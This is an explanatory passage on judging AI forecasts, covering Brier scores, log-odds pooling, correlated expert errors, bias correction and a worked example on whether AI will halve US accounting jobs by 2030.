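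The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones as well as for being calibrated. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. A better forecaster might say 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest. If it rains as often as she says, she is equally well calibrated but scores 0.09.

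A short track record is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Someone who rightly gives 70% to each of a series of events will have an average Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better), compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. Individual scores vary so much by luck that it takes about 84 independent questions for this gap to reach twice its standard error. AI outcomes are rarely independent, so judging an AI forecaster would take even more questions.

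### Combining two forecasts

Suppose AI experts give a milestone a 30% chance by 2030, superforecasters give it 10%, and a reader assigns them weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The simple average is

0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22%.

The alternative is to average the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). These are −0.847 for 30% and −2.197 for 10%. Their weighted average is −1.387, which converts back to a probability of 1/(1 + e^1.387), or 20%.

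The method of combining forecasts barely matters here, but it matters a great deal when someone gives an extreme answer. With equal weights, averaging probabilities of 50% and 0.1% gives about 25%, while averaging their log-odds gives only about 3%. A single answer of exactly zero would pull the log-odds result to zero. Since some researchers give full automation almost no chance this century, a reader should calculate both averages and be suspicious of any conclusion that depends on the method.

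The Good Judgment Project went further and pushed its combined forecasts away from 50%. Tetlock and colleagues credit this algorithm with a 35% improvement over unweighted averages. The adjustment makes sense if each forecaster has different evidence, because the combined evidence justifies more confidence than any one piece. Multiplying the log-odds in the example by 1.5 would turn 20% into 11%. But most forecasters of AI dates rely on the same few benchmarks and company announcements, and there are no past AGI arrivals for tuning the multiplier, so it is safer not to adjust the pooled figure.

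### Why 300 experts can be worth three

Averaging many opinions cancels errors only if the errors differ. If every pair of experts has errors with correlation ρ, and the experts are equally accurate, then the average of n experts is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 300 experts and a correlation of 0.3, this is 300/90.7, or about 3.3.

Suppose each expert's date is typically off by ten years. The average of 300 experts would be off by about seven months if their errors were independent, but by 5.5 years if the correlation between any two experts' errors were 0.3. Surveying 300 more experts of the same kind would hardly help, because any number of them is equivalent to at most 3.33 independent experts. Adding 300 people whose errors were unrelated to the first group's would cut the typical error to 3.9 years, even if they were no more accurate individually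 and their errors were just as correlated with one another.

Nobody has measured the correlation between experts' errors on AGI dates, so 0.3 is only an illustration. It is unlikely to be close to zero, because the experts share training, news and assumptions about future computing power. Superforecasters and economists can therefore be useful without being better than AI researchers, as long as they are reasonably accurate and make different mistakes.

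### Correcting for past errors

If a group has consistently erred in one direction, a reader can adjust its next forecast. Suppose a group gave many AI milestones a 20% chance and 40% of them happened. It stated odds of 1 to 4 when the true odds were 2 to 3, so its odds were too low by a factor of 8/3. If the group now gives a new milestone 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, multiplying by 8/3 gives odds of 8 to 7, which is 53%.

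The correction assumes that the cause of the error persists. The group may have been too cautious because investment in computing power kept growing faster than its members expected. If that growth stalls, they may become too optimistic, and the milestones they rate at 30% may happen only 15% of the time.

| What happens next | Expected Brier score at 30% | Expected Brier score at 53% |
|---|---|---|
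| The old bias continues | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| The trend reverses | 0.15 | 0.27 |

The correction gains about 0.05 if the bias continues and loses about 0.12 if the trend reverses, so making the full correction is better than making none only if the reader is at least 70% sure that the bias will continue. Someone who considers the two cases equally likely should forecast 34%, the average of 53% and 15%.

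Superforecasters have already raised their expectations for AI, so correcting their current forecasts based on their 2022 answers may adjust for the same error twice. A record of underestimating AI progress in mathematics and coding also gives little reason to expect faster progress in robotics than forecast.

### A procedure for a new claim

A reader can apply all this in seven steps:

1. Restate the claim as an event with a date and a probability.
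2. Split it into parts, and decide whose knowledge is relevant to each.
3. Find out what the experts were asked, how many answered, and what they stand to gain.
4. Look up how the same kind of people did on similar questions.
5. Start from the trend or from how often such things have happened before.
6. Combine the forecasts of groups that are likely to make different mistakes, and correct a past bias only if its cause persists.
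7. Decide in advance what evidence would change the answer.

A headline might read "AI will replace most accountants by 2030, say 70% of AI researchers". The article reports that 300 researchers answered, 12% of those invited. They were asked whether AI would be able to do most of an accountant's tasks by the end of 2030, which is a question about ability, but the headline makes a claim about jobs. The 70% is also the share of respondents who answered yes, and any of them might have been 51% sure or 99% sure.

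A version of the forecast that someone could score is that the United States will employ less than half as many accountants by the end of 2030 as it does today. For AI to cause this, it would have to become able to do most of accountants' work, and firms would then have to cut that many jobs.

AI researchers are worth listening to on the first part, but accountants should judge whether the work is good enough. Suppose the full survey results give a median probability of 60%. The researchers' record on coding benchmarks is weak evidence of how well they can forecast tax returns, so the reader does not use it to adjust the 60%. That figure is still a rough estimate, because the 300 answers may be no more informative than a few independent ones.

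For the second part, the reader starts from the fact that large occupations rarely lose half their jobs in four years, even when a machine can do much of the work. Suppose labour economists estimate a 2% chance of such a loss if AI has the ability, and superforecasters estimate 4%. With equal weights, both ways of combining these estimates give about 3%. Multiplying that by the 60% chance that AI has the ability gives roughly 2%, much lower than a reader of the headline would expect.

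The 2% could be several times too high or too low, but splitting the claim shows which news would matter. A new record on a bookkeeping benchmark would mainly affect the 60%. If the large accounting firms halved their graduate hiring in 2027, that would be a reason to raise the 3%.
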